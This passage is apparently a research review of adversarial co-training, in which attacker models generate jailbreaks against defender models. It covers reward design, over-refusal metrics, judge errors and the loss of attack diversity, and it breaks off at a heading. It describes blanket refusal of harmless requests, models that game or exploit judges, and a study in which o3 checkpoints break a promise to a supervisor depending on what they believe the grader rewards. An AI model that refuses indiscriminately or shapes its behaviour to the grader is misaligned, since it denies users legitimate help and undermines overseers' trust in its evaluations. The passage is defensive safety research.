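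Liu and colleagues still have a good reply, because they train on a different game from the one in the theorem. They describe the theorem as motivation for their method and acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach. To keep the defender useful, they add harmless requests and reward it for refusing only when it should. With both reward amounts set to 1, a defender that always refuses averages 1 on an even mix of harmful and harmless requests. A quarter of the prompts are harmless seeds that reach the defender unrewritten. A defender that answered only these, safely, and refused the rest would average 1.5, so always refusing is not a best response in this game.

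The same change creates a gap in the proof. In their appendix, Liu and colleagues treat the extra rewards as limits on which policies are allowed, and one limit is that the defender must not refuse harmless requests. This rules out a defender that refuses everything, which step 1 needs for its comparison with D\*. They nevertheless write that the theorem applies unchanged to this restricted game.

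One can repair step 1 by comparing D\* with a defender that refuses every harmful request and safely answers every harmless one. That defender would earn the maximum of 2 on every prompt, so v would be 2, and an equilibrium defender would have to do equally well on every prompt the attacker could send. This would guarantee usefulness as well as safety, but only if such a perfect defender exists. If it doesn't, comparing D\* with a defender that always refuses shows only that v ≥ 0, which is no longer enough. If the attacker disguises a harmful request so well that the judge labels it harmless, a harmful answer loses 1 for the harm and gains 1 for not refusing, so it earns 0, the same as a refusal. *MAGIC* avoids this tie by weighting harm at 1 and refusal at 0.5.

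In the later paper, La Malfa and colleagues propose making safety a strict requirement and then choosing, from the defenders that never fail, the one that is most helpful in the worst case. This rules out constant refusal whenever a safe and more helpful defender exists. Whether one exists depends partly on what the defender can see. They prove that if the same message can be an ordinary question in one conversation and the last piece of a harmful plan in another, a defender that sees only the current message can't avoid every failure and still give the person asking the ordinary question any help.

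## Refusals and judge errors that raise the reward

Blanket refusal and judge errors can both raise a defender's reward even if the attacks stay as varied as before. Comparing defenders on a fixed reference pool doesn't reveal either problem, so researchers need to rule out both before attributing a rise to skill or to less varied attacks.

### Blanket refusal

In Self-RedTeam, with both reward amounts set to 1 and an even mix of harmful and harmless prompts, a defender that always refuses averages 1, compared with 0 for one that answers everything and 2 for a perfect defender. A rise from 0 to 1 could therefore come from refusing more often, without the defender getting any better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Separate curves for the two kinds of prompt remove this ambiguity, and Bullwinkel and colleagues plot them for their system, AdvGRPO.

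In AdvGRPO, the defender's answer to a harmless request gets a helpfulness reward between 0 and 1, based on how well it fits the request and how detailed it is. But the model learns nothing from a group of answers with equal rewards, so a defender that already refused a request every time would not learn from that request to help. The helpfulness reward is therefore probably better at preventing blanket refusal than at reversing it.

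A defender trained with AdvGRPO could also score well by refusing anything written in the attacker's style, whatever it asks for, because the attacker rewrites only harmful requests and the harmless ones come unchanged from the dataset. Self-RedTeam penalises this shortcut because its attacker also rewrites half of the harmless seed requests. The attacker gets a small reward for keeping each seed's purpose. Without that reward, it could turn harmless seeds into harmful requests until the defender was right to refuse nearly everything.

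### Measuring benign compliance

Benign compliance is the share of harmless requests that a model answers, and over-refusal is the failure to answer them. A common test, XSTest, has 250 handwritten prompts that sound unsafe but are harmless, such as how to kill a computer process. It also has 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. WildJailbreak includes a harder set of harmless requests, written in the elaborate style of jailbreaks.

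Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam with LLM-LAT, a method that trains a model to stay safe while an algorithm disturbs its internal activations. LLM-LAT almost eliminated harmful answers, so it would have looked like an excellent defence to anyone who checked only the harmful prompts. But it also reduced compliance with XSTest's harmless prompts, from 92.4% to 0.4% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 94.8% to 55.2% on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The Self-RedTeam versions of the same two models answered 94.8% and 96.4% of the harmless prompts.

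Self-RedTeam looks worse on the harder set. After self-play, all four ordinary safety-trained models answered slightly more of XSTest's harmless prompts but refused more of WildJailbreak's. Llama's refusals on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts rose from 1.6% to 6.4%, and those of a Llama version whose refusal behaviour had been removed beforehand rose from 0.8% to 19.4%. The models seem to have become less likely to refuse because of alarming words and more likely to refuse because of elaborate framing, which would fit with their having partly learned to recognise the attacker's style. Letting the models reason before answering helped a great deal. The ordinary Llama model answered 93.6% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts with that step and only 52.8% without it.

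Compliance is also a poor measure of answer quality. Self-RedTeam's game gives the same reward for any harmless answer to a harmless request, however poor. After self-play alone, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 97.1% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 95.6%, but its win rate against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2, a test of ordinary instruction-following, fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Liu and colleagues raised the win rate to 38.1% by mixing in examples of good answers during training, but the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks also rose, from 27.2% to 37.2%.

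### Separating caution from discrimination

Even a modest increase in refusals can account for a large fall in attack success. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell signals from noise, offers a way to estimate how much. Suppose a model gives each request a suspicion score and refuses the request if the score passes a threshold. Suppose also that the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the curves, in standard deviations, is

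d′ = z(h) − z(r)

where h is the share of harmful requests the model blocks, r is the share of harmless requests it refuses, and z converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve. A more cautious model has a lower threshold, which raises both h and r but leaves d′ unchanged. A model that is better at telling the two kinds of request apart has a higher d′.

The table applies this to Liu and colleagues' results for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on WildJailbreak. Its last column estimates how often each version would fail if all three refused 4.5% of the harmless requests.

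| Version | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests refused | d′ | Estimated failures at equal caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.8% | 0.8% | 1.76 | 47% |
| Fixed collection of attacks | 48.6% | 1.7% | 2.09 | 35% |
| Self-play | 72.8% | 4.5% | 2.30 | 27% |

The self-play defender still does better, but its lead over the defender trained on fixed attacks shrinks from 24 percentage points to about 8. On requests that look more like the attacks, caution may explain most of the lead, although the two defenders' nearly equal compliance on XSTest had suggested that caution played no part. The estimate is rough because it counts every safe answer to a harmful request as a refusal, and because a few misclassified answers would change d′ noticeably at such low refusal rates.

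### Judges that accept unsafe answers

All of these figures depend on a human or automated judge classifying the answers correctly. Suppose a defender fails on 30% of attacks throughout training. If the judge misses 10% of the failures early on and 60% later, the recorded attack success rate falls from 27% to 12%, although the defender is no safer. This can happen even if the judge stays the same, because training reinforces harmful answers that score well by mistake, so the defender's failures can shift towards the kinds that the judge misses.

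One such shift is a change of language. A judge might give a harmful answer a low score because it is partly in another script. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore set the defender's reward to zero if the request is in English and more than 30% of the letters in the answer are non-Latin. A simple program counts the letters, so persuasive text in the answer can't sway the result. But the rule covers only the evasion its designers foresaw. An answer in French would pass because French uses Latin letters.

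Attackers can also exploit a judge. In AdvGRPO's multi-turn training, the attacker often started answering the harmful request itself instead of persuading the defender to do so. Bullwinkel and colleagues set the attack-quality reward to zero when headings, numbered lists or code blocks indicate this. Wallace and colleagues use both programs and language models to check GPT-Red's attacks, and invalid attacks earn no reward. The checks can require, for instance, that a planted instruction fit the normal format of a tool's output or stay below a certain length. Wallace and colleagues judge these checks highly effective based on a qualitative assessment, but they give no error rate.

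False successes by the attacker lower the defender's reward, so they can't directly cause it to rise. But if an attacker relies on invalid attacks early in training and the checks then steer it away from those attacks, the defender's reward may recover even though the defender hasn't improved.

### Three checks on the judge

Liu and colleagues give three reasons to think that Self-RedTeam's gains are not an artefact of WildGuard, the classifier that set its rewards.

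A defender trained with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and evaluated with WildGuard did better than the defender trained with WildGuard on 8 of 11 measures. It tied on one and did slightly worse on the two that measure benign compliance. If the original defender had mainly learned to exploit WildGuard's errors, it should have had the advantage when WildGuard did the scoring, so this is good evidence against an explanation based on errors peculiar to one judge. It does not rule out errors that both classifiers make. Refusals could also explain part of the improvement, because the new defender did slightly worse on benign compliance.

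The tests with adaptive attacks used judges other than WildGuard. A HarmBench classifier scored PAIR and AutoDAN, which evolves prompts by selection and mutation. GPT-4o scored X-Teaming, which attacks over several turns. Attack success fell in every case. A defender that had only learned to exploit WildGuard's errors would probably have done worse. But these tests changed the attacks along with the judge, so they can't show how many failures WildGuard missed in training. Some of the drops were also small. X-Teaming used 50 harmful requests, and its success rate against the 14-billion-parameter model fell from 76% to 66%, a difference of five requests.

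Liu and colleagues' remaining evidence comes from XSTest, StrongREJECT, DAN and OR-Bench, which they describe as scored against predefined labels instead of by a guard model. Fixed labels prevent the judge from mistaking a harmful request for a harmless one, but according to the paper's appendix, a classifier still decides whether the model's answer was a refusal or contained harmful material. The researchers first cut each answer to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the classifier could miss harmful material late in a long answer. Liu and colleagues write that Self-RedTeam improves on all four benchmarks, but on StrongREJECT the Llama model's rate of safe responses fell from 0.971 to 0.958.

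Together, the checks make it unlikely that WildGuard's errors explain most of the improvement. A more direct check would be to have several other judges and some people score the same defender answers from late in training. Because only the judge would differ, the disagreements would show roughly how many failures WildGuard had missed.

### Defenders that behave well for the judge

Even with a perfectly accurate judge, a defender might behave safely because it expects a judge to reward safe behaviour, and behave differently where it expects no judge or a different one. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking and define it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A grader is anything that scores the model, including a judge.

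Reward-seeking is different from exploiting a judge's errors, which is usually called reward hacking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives an example of reward-seeking without reward hacking, in which a model could cheat on a programming task by writing the expected test results into its code but holds back because a grader would probably notice. Reward hacking can also happen without reward-seeking, as it would if a defender slipped into another language merely because such answers had scored well in training.

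A reward-seeker and a well-meaning model act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues change what the model believes about the grader. They train two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty while the leadership prefers finishing the task. The researchers then give both copies a coding task that a model can complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

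The models were checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run without safety training. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. A late checkpoint broke it 87% and 9% of the time, respectively, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In 14 separate coding tests, the models' tendency to side with the grader also grew during training. Their choices between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little, so the later models had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

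It is unclear how common this is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect.

Judge errors in training might make a model more likely to tailor its behaviour to the grader. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Its behaviour shifted by 86 percentage points towards what it expected the grader to favour, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

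### What this implies for varied opponents

More varied training may encourage such strategies rather than remove them. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research and others, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including reward-seeking. In the simpler mathematical model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end if training is varied enough.

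A rough calculation shows why. If a defender gets 1,000 useful updates from a single attack family, a defence specific to that family can benefit from all of them. If the updates are spread evenly over ten families, each specific defence benefits from only 100, while a strategy that works against all ten can still benefit from 1,000. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly suggests that widely applicable patterns of thought may become dominant because training reinforces them in more circumstances.

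A defender can earn reward against every attack family by working out what a request would actually lead to, which is what developers want. It can also do so by refusing everything, exploiting a flaw in a judge that scores all the families, or working out what the judge wants. A more varied opponent pool makes all four strategies more attractive than memorising particular attacks, but it doesn't favour the first over the others. Adding harmless requests penalises blanket refusal, and changing the judge can expose a flaw in the old one. Neither reliably removes reward-seeking, because a capable reward-seeker can answer the harmless requests and adapt to the new judge. Højmark and colleagues argue for this reason that widening the range of training tasks is not enough.

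For defenders, this is still a prediction. The o3 experiments measured coding and honesty in a model that had not trained against an attacker, so they don't show that varied attackers make a defender more reward-seeking. To test this, researchers could adapt the method to compare an early and a late checkpoint of a co-trained defender. They would teach some copies of each checkpoint that the judge rewards refusing a certain kind of borderline request while the developers want it answered, and teach other copies the reverse. If the late checkpoint followed the judge much more than the early one did, part of the defender's rising reward would probably reflect a better model of the judge.

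## How and why the attacks become less varied

Whether a set of attacks is varied depends on what counts as a different attack. Two attacks can share hardly any words and still rely on the same idea. Researchers compare attacks by meaning, wording or strategy, and the attacks from a single training run can be varied by one of these measures but not by another.

### Measuring variety

To compare meanings, researchers use an encoder to turn each attack into a list of numbers, then calculate the cosine distance between each pair of lists. This distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists, so it is near 0 for attacks with nearly the same meaning. The average over all pairs measures how varied the whole set is. To compare wording, researchers count the word sequences that attacks share. Self-BLEU, a common score based on these counts, rises as the attacks repeat more of each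 other's phrases.

To compare strategies, a classifier or a language model assigns each attack to a family. The number of families in use says little if nearly all attacks come from one of them. Researchers therefore calculate an effective number of strategies, which is the number of equally common families that would be just as concentrated. If pₖ is the share of family k, one version is

effective number = 1 / Σₖ pₖ²

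For four families with shares of 79, 9, 6 and 6%, the effective number is 1 / (0.624 + 0.008 + 0.004 + 0.004), or about 1.6. The sum of squares is also the chance that two randomly chosen attacks belong to the same family, here 64%. *ASPIRE* (2026), which describes a system for finding planted-instruction attacks, uses the chance that two attacks belong to different categories as its index and notes that the most common categories largely determine it. Another version of the effective number is 2 to the power of H, where H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ is the Shannon entropy of the shares. This version gives rare families more weight and comes to 2.1 for the same four shares, so effective numbers are comparable only if researchers calculated them the same way.

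*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) warns that attacks with varied embeddings, the encoder's lists of numbers, do not necessarily vary in style or kind of harm. Measured variety also depends on which attacks researchers include. An attacker that merely stops writing attacks that never work becomes less varied, but the defender loses little from this. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), which studies models trained on problems with checkable answers, therefore measures variety only among successful outputs. It treats a shift from failed to successful outputs as ordinary learning, and uses "collapse" only when the successes become concentrated on far fewer approaches.

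### Attack diversity retention in three co-trained runs

The most detailed measurements of narrowing come from the two studies that Tava published in November 2026. Their main measure is attack diversity retention (ADR), which compares the trained attacker with the same attacker before training:

ADR(u) = Σ_b d_b(u) / Σ_b d_b(0)

Here d_b(u) is the average cosine distance between attacks on harmful request b after update u, and d_b(0) is the same distance for the untrained attacker. An ADR of 1 means the attacker has kept its original spread, and 0.6 means it has lost 40% of it. After each update, the attacker writes eight attacks for each of 26 requests that it doesn't train on. ADR compares only attacks on the same request, so variety among the requests doesn't raise it.

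The first study has three co-trained runs with different random seeds. In each round, the attacker is updated twice and then the defender once. The attacker learns by GRPO from 16 attacks on each of 96 requests, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The defender learns by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers, here a refusal over the harmful answer that the attack drew from the defender. Tava decided in advance to call the attacks less varied only if the whole 95% confidence interval for ADR was below 0.75 and the attacks remained effective.

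| ADR after | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 4 | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Round 8 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Round 12 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

All three runs first met the criterion at round 12. In two runs the attacks became more varied before they became less so, with ADR reaching 1.41 after one update in run 1 and 1.66 after two in run 2. Tava stopped at round 12 after seeing ADR clearly below the threshold in every run, which makes the final intervals somewhat optimistic. But the three runs ended with very similar ADRs after a long decline, so the stopping point probably doesn't explain the result.

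Runs 1 and 3 both had an ADR of 0.63, but they ended with different mixes of strategies. In run 1, requests framed as fiction or hypotheticals made up 79% of successful attacks at the last update, for an effective number of about 1.6 families. In run 3, the four leading families had shares of 32, 30, 19 and 17%, for an effective number of about 3.9. Someone who relied on strategy labels would have seen severe narrowing in run 1 and none in run 3, where one family had made up 59% of successes at the first update.

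### With and without a changing defender

These runs can't show whether co-training caused the narrowing, because the defender changed in all of them. So in the second study, Tava compared three versions of the experiment over 24 attacker updates. One repeated the co-training, one froze the defender in its original state, and one repeated the co-training with the attacker's learning rate halved, which makes each update smaller.

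| | Co-trained defender | Frozen defender | Co-trained, half attacker learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR at iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR at iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| First iteration with ADR below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Attack success against the original defender, iteration 12 | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Attack success against the original defender, iteration 24 | 84% | 67% | 53% |

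By iteration 24, the attacker facing a frozen defender and the one facing a changing defender differed in spread by only 0.033, which is small enough to be chance. Co-training had appeared to protect variety halfway through, when the first attacker had lost half its spread and the second about a tenth.

Each arm had only one run with one seed, which is a serious weakness. The co-trained and frozen arms had identical set-ups until the first defender update, after iteration 2, but by then their ADR already differed by 0.16. The study's confidence intervals reflect variation between requests, not between runs, so they can't show how much of a difference between arms is due to chance.

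### Six possible causes

Tava examined six possible causes of the narrowing, each at a different point in the training loop.

Attacks became less varied sooner against a frozen defender than against one that trained alongside the attacker. If the defender caused the narrowing by learning to block one kind of attack after another, attacks should have narrowed less when it was frozen. Defender updates also had little effect on which attacks worked. In the co-trained arm, attacks that resembled an earlier success had an advantage of 14 percentage points just after a defender update and 13 points when the defender had not changed.

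The selection of training examples, another possible cause, does not explain the loss of variety. Each attacker update uses at most 512 attacks, drawn at random from the 1,170 to 1,490 that carry a learning signal. An unrepresentative draw could distort what the attacker learns, but the selected attacks were 98 to 101% as varied as the full set. Their mix of attack families also differed from that of all the attacks with a learning signal by only 1.6 percentage points on average.

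A few very large updates might also have made the attacks less varied in a way that was hard to reverse. Tava tracked the KL divergence, which measures how far the attacker's choice of words has moved from the original model's. It was below 3 for most updates but reached 2,562 at the second update of the frozen arm. The arm with half the learning rate had only small updates and still lost 30% of its spread, so large updates can't be the main cause. They may have made the frozen arm lose variety sooner.

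The lower learning rate seems to have slowed training overall, including the attacker's progress. When between 40 and 50% of attacks succeeded, ADR averaged 0.75 in the lower-rate arm and 0.93 in the ordinary co-trained arm. In this pair of runs, smaller updates therefore did not help the attacker stay varied as it became more effective.

### Length and wording

Some of the narrowing could also come from the way variety is measured. Attacks grew from an average of 221 characters to between 311 and 418, and the encoder tends to place longer texts closer together. Tava's first study shows this pattern even before training: the untrained attackers' attacks were 0.24 to 0.26 apart in the shortest third of pairs and about 0.20 apart in the longest third.

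When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, ADR at iteration 24 rose from 0.552 to 0.68 in the co-trained arm, from 0.519 to 0.57 in the frozen arm and from 0.705 to 0.84 in the arm with half the learning rate. Length would account for roughly 30%, 10% and half of the decline in these arms, respectively. These shares are unreliable because most pairs fell into the longest band, and because the same correction changed ADR by only about 0.02 on a fresh set of attacks from the co-trained attacker. In the first study, the correction raised the final figures from 0.61–0.63 to 0.68–0.72. Attacks still became less varied in every case, but the decline is smaller than in the uncorrected figures.

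Word overlap showed no narrowing. Tava counted how many three-word sequences two attacks on the same request had in common and found almost none at the start or the end. The attacks' difference score was therefore close to its maximum from the beginning, and could hardly register a change in either direction. This measure would miss even an obvious shared pattern. For example, two 50-word attacks that begin with the same four words contain 94 different three-word sequences between them and share only 2, so they still score as 98% different.

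In the last four iterations, 83 to 88% of the co-trained attacker's training attacks began with the same four words, up from 7 to 16% in iterations 7 to 11. This is useful evidence that the attacks became more alike, because counting shared openings doesn't require an encoder. The strategy labels are not an independent check on the embeddings, since the same encoder assigns them by matching each attack to a short description.

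### How a success-only reward copies a narrow set of attacks

The two remaining causes act together. Some attacks work more often than others, even against a fixed defender and judge. Tava calls this a success edge. Training then makes the more successful attacks more common because the reward measures only success.

In all three arms, attacks that began with the most common opening succeeded 5 to 16 percentage points more often than the others, and attacks similar to a successful attack from the previous round still succeeded 10 to 14 points more often in the second half of training.

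Successful attacks were also more alike than attacks in general. In the second study, the distance between successful attacks on the same request was 70 to 93% of the distance between all attacks on it. Tava found the same pattern in all 72 attacker updates of the three earlier runs, starting with the first. GRPO gives the successes in a mixed group a positive advantage, so each update pulls the attacker towards a narrower set of attacks than the one it just wrote. The successes in its next batch are again more alike than the rest. The ratio of the distance between successful attacks to the distance between all attacks stayed roughly level while the overall spread shrank, so the successful attacks became more alike too, and the attacker was not merely no longer writing attacks that failed.

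A framing that succeeds slightly more often than another can become far more common over repeated rounds of training. Suppose two framings start equally common, one works 60% of the time and the other 50%, and each new batch contains them in proportion to their successes in the last batch. The ratio of the better framing to the other then grows by a factor of 0.60 / 0.50 = 1.2 each round. The better one makes up 90% of attacks after 12 rounds and 99% after 24, although the other still works half the time. GRPO does not copy attacks in quite this way, but the co-trained arm ended in a similar position. In its last six iterations, 62% of attacks with the common opening succeeded, compared with 52% of the few that began differently.

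Attacks can become less varied even without such an edge. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026), a small model trained with GRPO chose among answers, three of which were equally correct. It settled on one of the three even when they began equally likely. All correct answers receive the same advantage, but one comes up slightly more often by chance, so training reinforces it more often and makes it more common still. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) calls this a rich-get-richer loop. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers have documented similar collapses in several areas of reinforcement learning.

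The simple model in which the push on family k is πₖ(fₖ − J) shows why. Suppose 60% of attacks use one framing and 30% use another, both always work, and the remaining 10% always fail. The attacker's average success rate J is then 0.90. The push is 0.60 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.06 on the common framing and 0.30 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.03 on the rarer one, so the common framing's lead grows even though both work equally well. Chance differences in how common each framing is can grow in this way, which may help explain why Tava's runs ended with such different mixes of families.

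A reward that depends only on success does not encourage variety, because an attacker that always succeeds with one attack gets the same reward as one that always succeeds with a thousand. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that infinitely many policies tie for the highest reward in this case. A penalty for drifting from the original model can break the tie. As the penalty's weight approaches zero, the best policy approaches the original model restricted to its successful outputs, in their original proportions.

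Tava's attacker had a small penalty of this kind, but its attacks narrowed well beyond that point. In the first half of the frozen arm, successful attacks had 79 to 92% of the spread of all attacks. An attacker that had only stopped writing failures should have ended with an ADR roughly in that range, but Tava's ended at 0.52. The comparison is approximate because the two figures come from different requests. The gap suggests that the penalty did not preserve the variety of successful attacks in practice, whatever it might achieve at the theoretical optimum.

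GRPO's strong reinforcement of rare successes may explain part of why the attacks become less varied, but not all of it. A single success among 16 attacks gets an advantage of 3.87. In the three earlier runs, groups with a single success supplied 45 to 66% of all positive advantage over the first three updates. Their share fell to 2 to 8% over the last three, yet the attacks continued to become less varied.

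The loop is still a hypothesis. Tava did not change the reward in any arm and did not measure whether an update made a given attack more likely. In the three earlier runs, a family that was over-represented among successes was hardly more likely to grow at the next update (rank correlations of 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01). The correlations were higher in the three newer arms (0.65, 0.49 and 0.30). It is also unknown why some families are over-represented among successes. The cause could be a weakness of the defender or a quality of the attacks themselves, or the judge may wrongly count certain attacks as successes. A single classifier judged all the attacks, and no one checked its decisions by hand.

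### Narrowing while the defender loses

In both studies, attack success rose as variety fell, so neither shows a false defensive gain. This is as expected, because the loop moves the attacker towards attacks that work. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' co-training, the defender's reward rose while the attacks became less varied, which comes closer to a false gain.

Tava's defender produced one misleading number, its training accuracy. At each defender update from round 8 onwards, its accuracy on the last 20 training pairs was 1.00, the highest possible score, yet 57 to 65% of training attacks still succeeded against it over the last four iterations. Both can be true because a pair counts as correct if the updated defender favours the refusal over the harmful answer more strongly than the original defender did. The updated defender can meet that standard on every pair and still be more likely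 to give the harmful answer than to refuse. It had shifted towards refusing the attacks it had already seen, but not enough to stop the next ones.

### Randomness in words and variety in strategy

An obvious remedy is to make the attacker's writing more random. A language model writes one token at a time, and the entropy of each choice is low when the model is nearly certain of the next token. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw this entropy fall during training and tested two ways to keep it up. One adds a bonus for entropy in the first five tokens of an attack, where the attacker tends to commit to a strategy. The other, on-policy entropy-flow optimization (OPEFO), scales individual updates so that those raising entropy balance those lowering it.

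They trained three 14-billion-parameter attackers for 200 steps against an unchanging GPT-4.1, then had each write eight attacks for every test request.

| | No entropy control | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (lower means more varied wording) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Average embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

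The bonus made the attacker much less predictable. An entropy of 1.02 corresponds to about 2.8 equally likely next tokens, and 1.60 to about 5. Self-BLEU also improved by more than a quarter. But the researchers found little new when they read the attacks. Without entropy control, and with OPEFO, the attacker nearly always presented the request as part of a thriller or crime novel. With the bonus, it also used documentaries, screenplays and training courses, but these were still harmless-looking settings for the same request. Raising the bonus's maximum strength from 0.10 to 0.15 made the attacks incoherent.

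The results make sense if most of the randomness is in the wording. An attacker can begin the same story in many ways, so it can have high token entropy and only one strategy. Word overlap was misleading here in the opposite way from Tava's study, where it missed a real loss of variety. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the reward causes the collapse and that preventing it would probably require rewarding differences in strategy or meaning. Tava also considers changing the reward the most promising way to prevent narrowing.

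This experiment trained only the attacker, so its figures do not measure narrowing during co-training. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that co-training also reduced variety, but give no comparable measurements. They chose the defender checkpoint at which the attacker's reward first levelled off, because further training risked fitting the defender to a narrow set of attacks.

### Does co-training prevent narrowing or delay it?

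Liu and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion about co-training. They compared an attacker trained by self-play with one trained against a fixed defender, taking about 250 attacks from each near the end of training. GPT-4o assigned each attack to one of 35 published tactics. The attacker facing a fixed defender used one tactic, placing the request in a detailed context, for 86.3% of its attacks. In self-play, the three most common tactics accounted for 29.8, 27.6 and 24.4% of attacks. The effective number of tactics, calculated from the Shannon entropy, was 4.6 in self-play and 1.9 with the fixed defender.

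By embedding similarity, the self-play attacks were also 17.8% more varied than those of the attacker trained against a fixed defender. That attacker's output became steadily less varied during training. In a separate comparison, the self-play attacks were about 4% more varied than the untrained model's. The untrained model assigned a much lower probability to the self-play attacks than to its own (perplexity of up to 24.7, compared with 8.6). This suggests the attacker had learned to write something new, although strange wording alone would also raise perplexity.

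However, a changing defender was not enough by itself to keep the attacks varied. When Liu and colleagues removed the hidden reasoning that the models write before each move, self-play produced the least varied attacks of all, even less varied than those of the attacker with a fixed defender. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that co-evolution, rather than any particular training ingredient, drives the variety. The contrast in tactics was also much smaller for harmless seeds alone (effective numbers of about 4.9 and 3.3) than for the full sample.

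Tava concludes that defender updates delay narrowing by about six iterations but don't prevent it. The co-trained arm first fell below an ADR of 0.75 at iteration 16, and the frozen arm at iteration 10. But the three earlier co-trained runs first fell below 0.75 at iterations 12, 10 and 11, so the delay may be much shorter. There is better evidence that the frozen arm narrowed further at first. At iteration 12 its ADR was 0.496, while the four co-trained runs had ADRs of 0.70, 0.76, 0.70 and 0.891.

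Part of the disagreement with Liu and colleagues may come from differences in how much the defenders learned. In the simple model, an attacker moves away from a family of attacks only when it succeeds less often than the attacker's average attack. In Liu and colleagues' self-play, the defender became much harder to beat, so a tactic that grew too common could lose its advantage. Tava's defender had only about 12 small training steps after every second attacker update, and the most common opening kept working better than the alternatives, so training didn't push the attacker away from it. A stronger defender might have changed this, although Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker stayed narrow against a defender that improved a great deal.

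The measurements also differ in what they can detect. ADR compares attacks on the same request, while Liu and colleagues classified attacks written for many different seeds. An attacker that used one tactic for fraud and another for hacking, and repeated itself on every fraud request, would look varied by their measure and narrow by ADR. This can explain only part of the difference in results, because Tava found that attacks on different requests also became more alike, with the distance between them falling from 0.232 to 0.136 in the co-trained arm.

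When training stops may matter just as much. If Tava had stopped the co-trained arm at iteration 8, its attacker would have had an ADR of 1.105 and at least one successful attack on 24 of the 26 requests. That would have suggested that co-training makes attacks both stronger and more varied. Liu and colleagues stopped after 200 steps, and nobody has shown whether the variety they measured would last with longer training. Their 200 steps can't be compared with Tava's 8 iterations, because the systems use very different learning rates and batch sizes.

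Even a delay in the loss of variety could be useful. When 40 to 50% of attacks succeeded, the attacker in Tava's co-trained arm had kept 93% of its original spread, compared with 68% for the attacker facing a frozen defender. Each figure comes from only a few checkpoints. If the difference is real, co-training did more than slow the attacker's progress, because for a time it produced attacks that were just as effective and considerably more varied.

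## How the two sides adapt to each other, and how cross-play reveals it

Even when the attacks stay varied, a defender can rely on patterns specific to the one attacker it trains with. Its reward then rises while it improves little against other attackers. The training curve can't reveal this because it only measures reward against that attacker. Cross-play can, by pairing the defender with attackers from other points in training or from other training runs.

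### Surface cues

A surface cue is a feature of an attack's text unrelated to the harm requested, such as a stock opening or leftover formatting. The attacker's successes may share a cue by chance, and training then reinforces it along with whatever made the attacks work. If harmless requests rarely contain the cue, the defender can earn as much reward by refusing everything that contains it as by working out what each request would lead to. Detecting the cue is usually easier, so the defender may well learn to do that first.

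Suppose 85% of the training attacker's attacks share an opening, and the defender learns to refuse anything that starts with it. The defender still blocks only 40% of other attacks, as it did before training. Its overall block rate rises from 40% to 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 91%, but it is no better than before against an attacker from another run that never uses the opening.

Tava's co-trained run had the conditions for this. More than four-fifths of the attacks late in training began with the same four words. The harmless examples in the defender's training probably seldom began that way, since they came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The defender also fitted its training pairs very closely. Its average loss, the error that training reduces, fell from 0.616 in the first round to between 0.02 and 0.06 in the last two.

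Yet the defender doesn't seem to have learned to refuse attacks based on the opening. Late in the run, attacks that used it still succeeded more often than other attacks against the current defender. Longer defender training might have given a different result.

In La Malfa and colleagues' work, the 3-billion-parameter attacker sometimes left phrases such as "revised prompt" in its attacks, which is another possible cue for the defender. A defender could learn to refuse when it sees these phrases, which few real users would write. Their defender must have learned more than this, because its failure rate on DAN, the set of older jailbreaks, fell from 67.7% to 32.0%.

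Researchers who suspect that a defender relies on a particular cue can remove the cue from saved attacks, without changing the request, and add it to harmless requests. If the defender then blocks fewer of the attacks or refuses more of the harmless requests, it relies on the cue. This test works only for cues that somebody has thought of, while cross-play can also expose reliance on others, because attackers from other runs are likely to have different habits.

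### When one side stops learning

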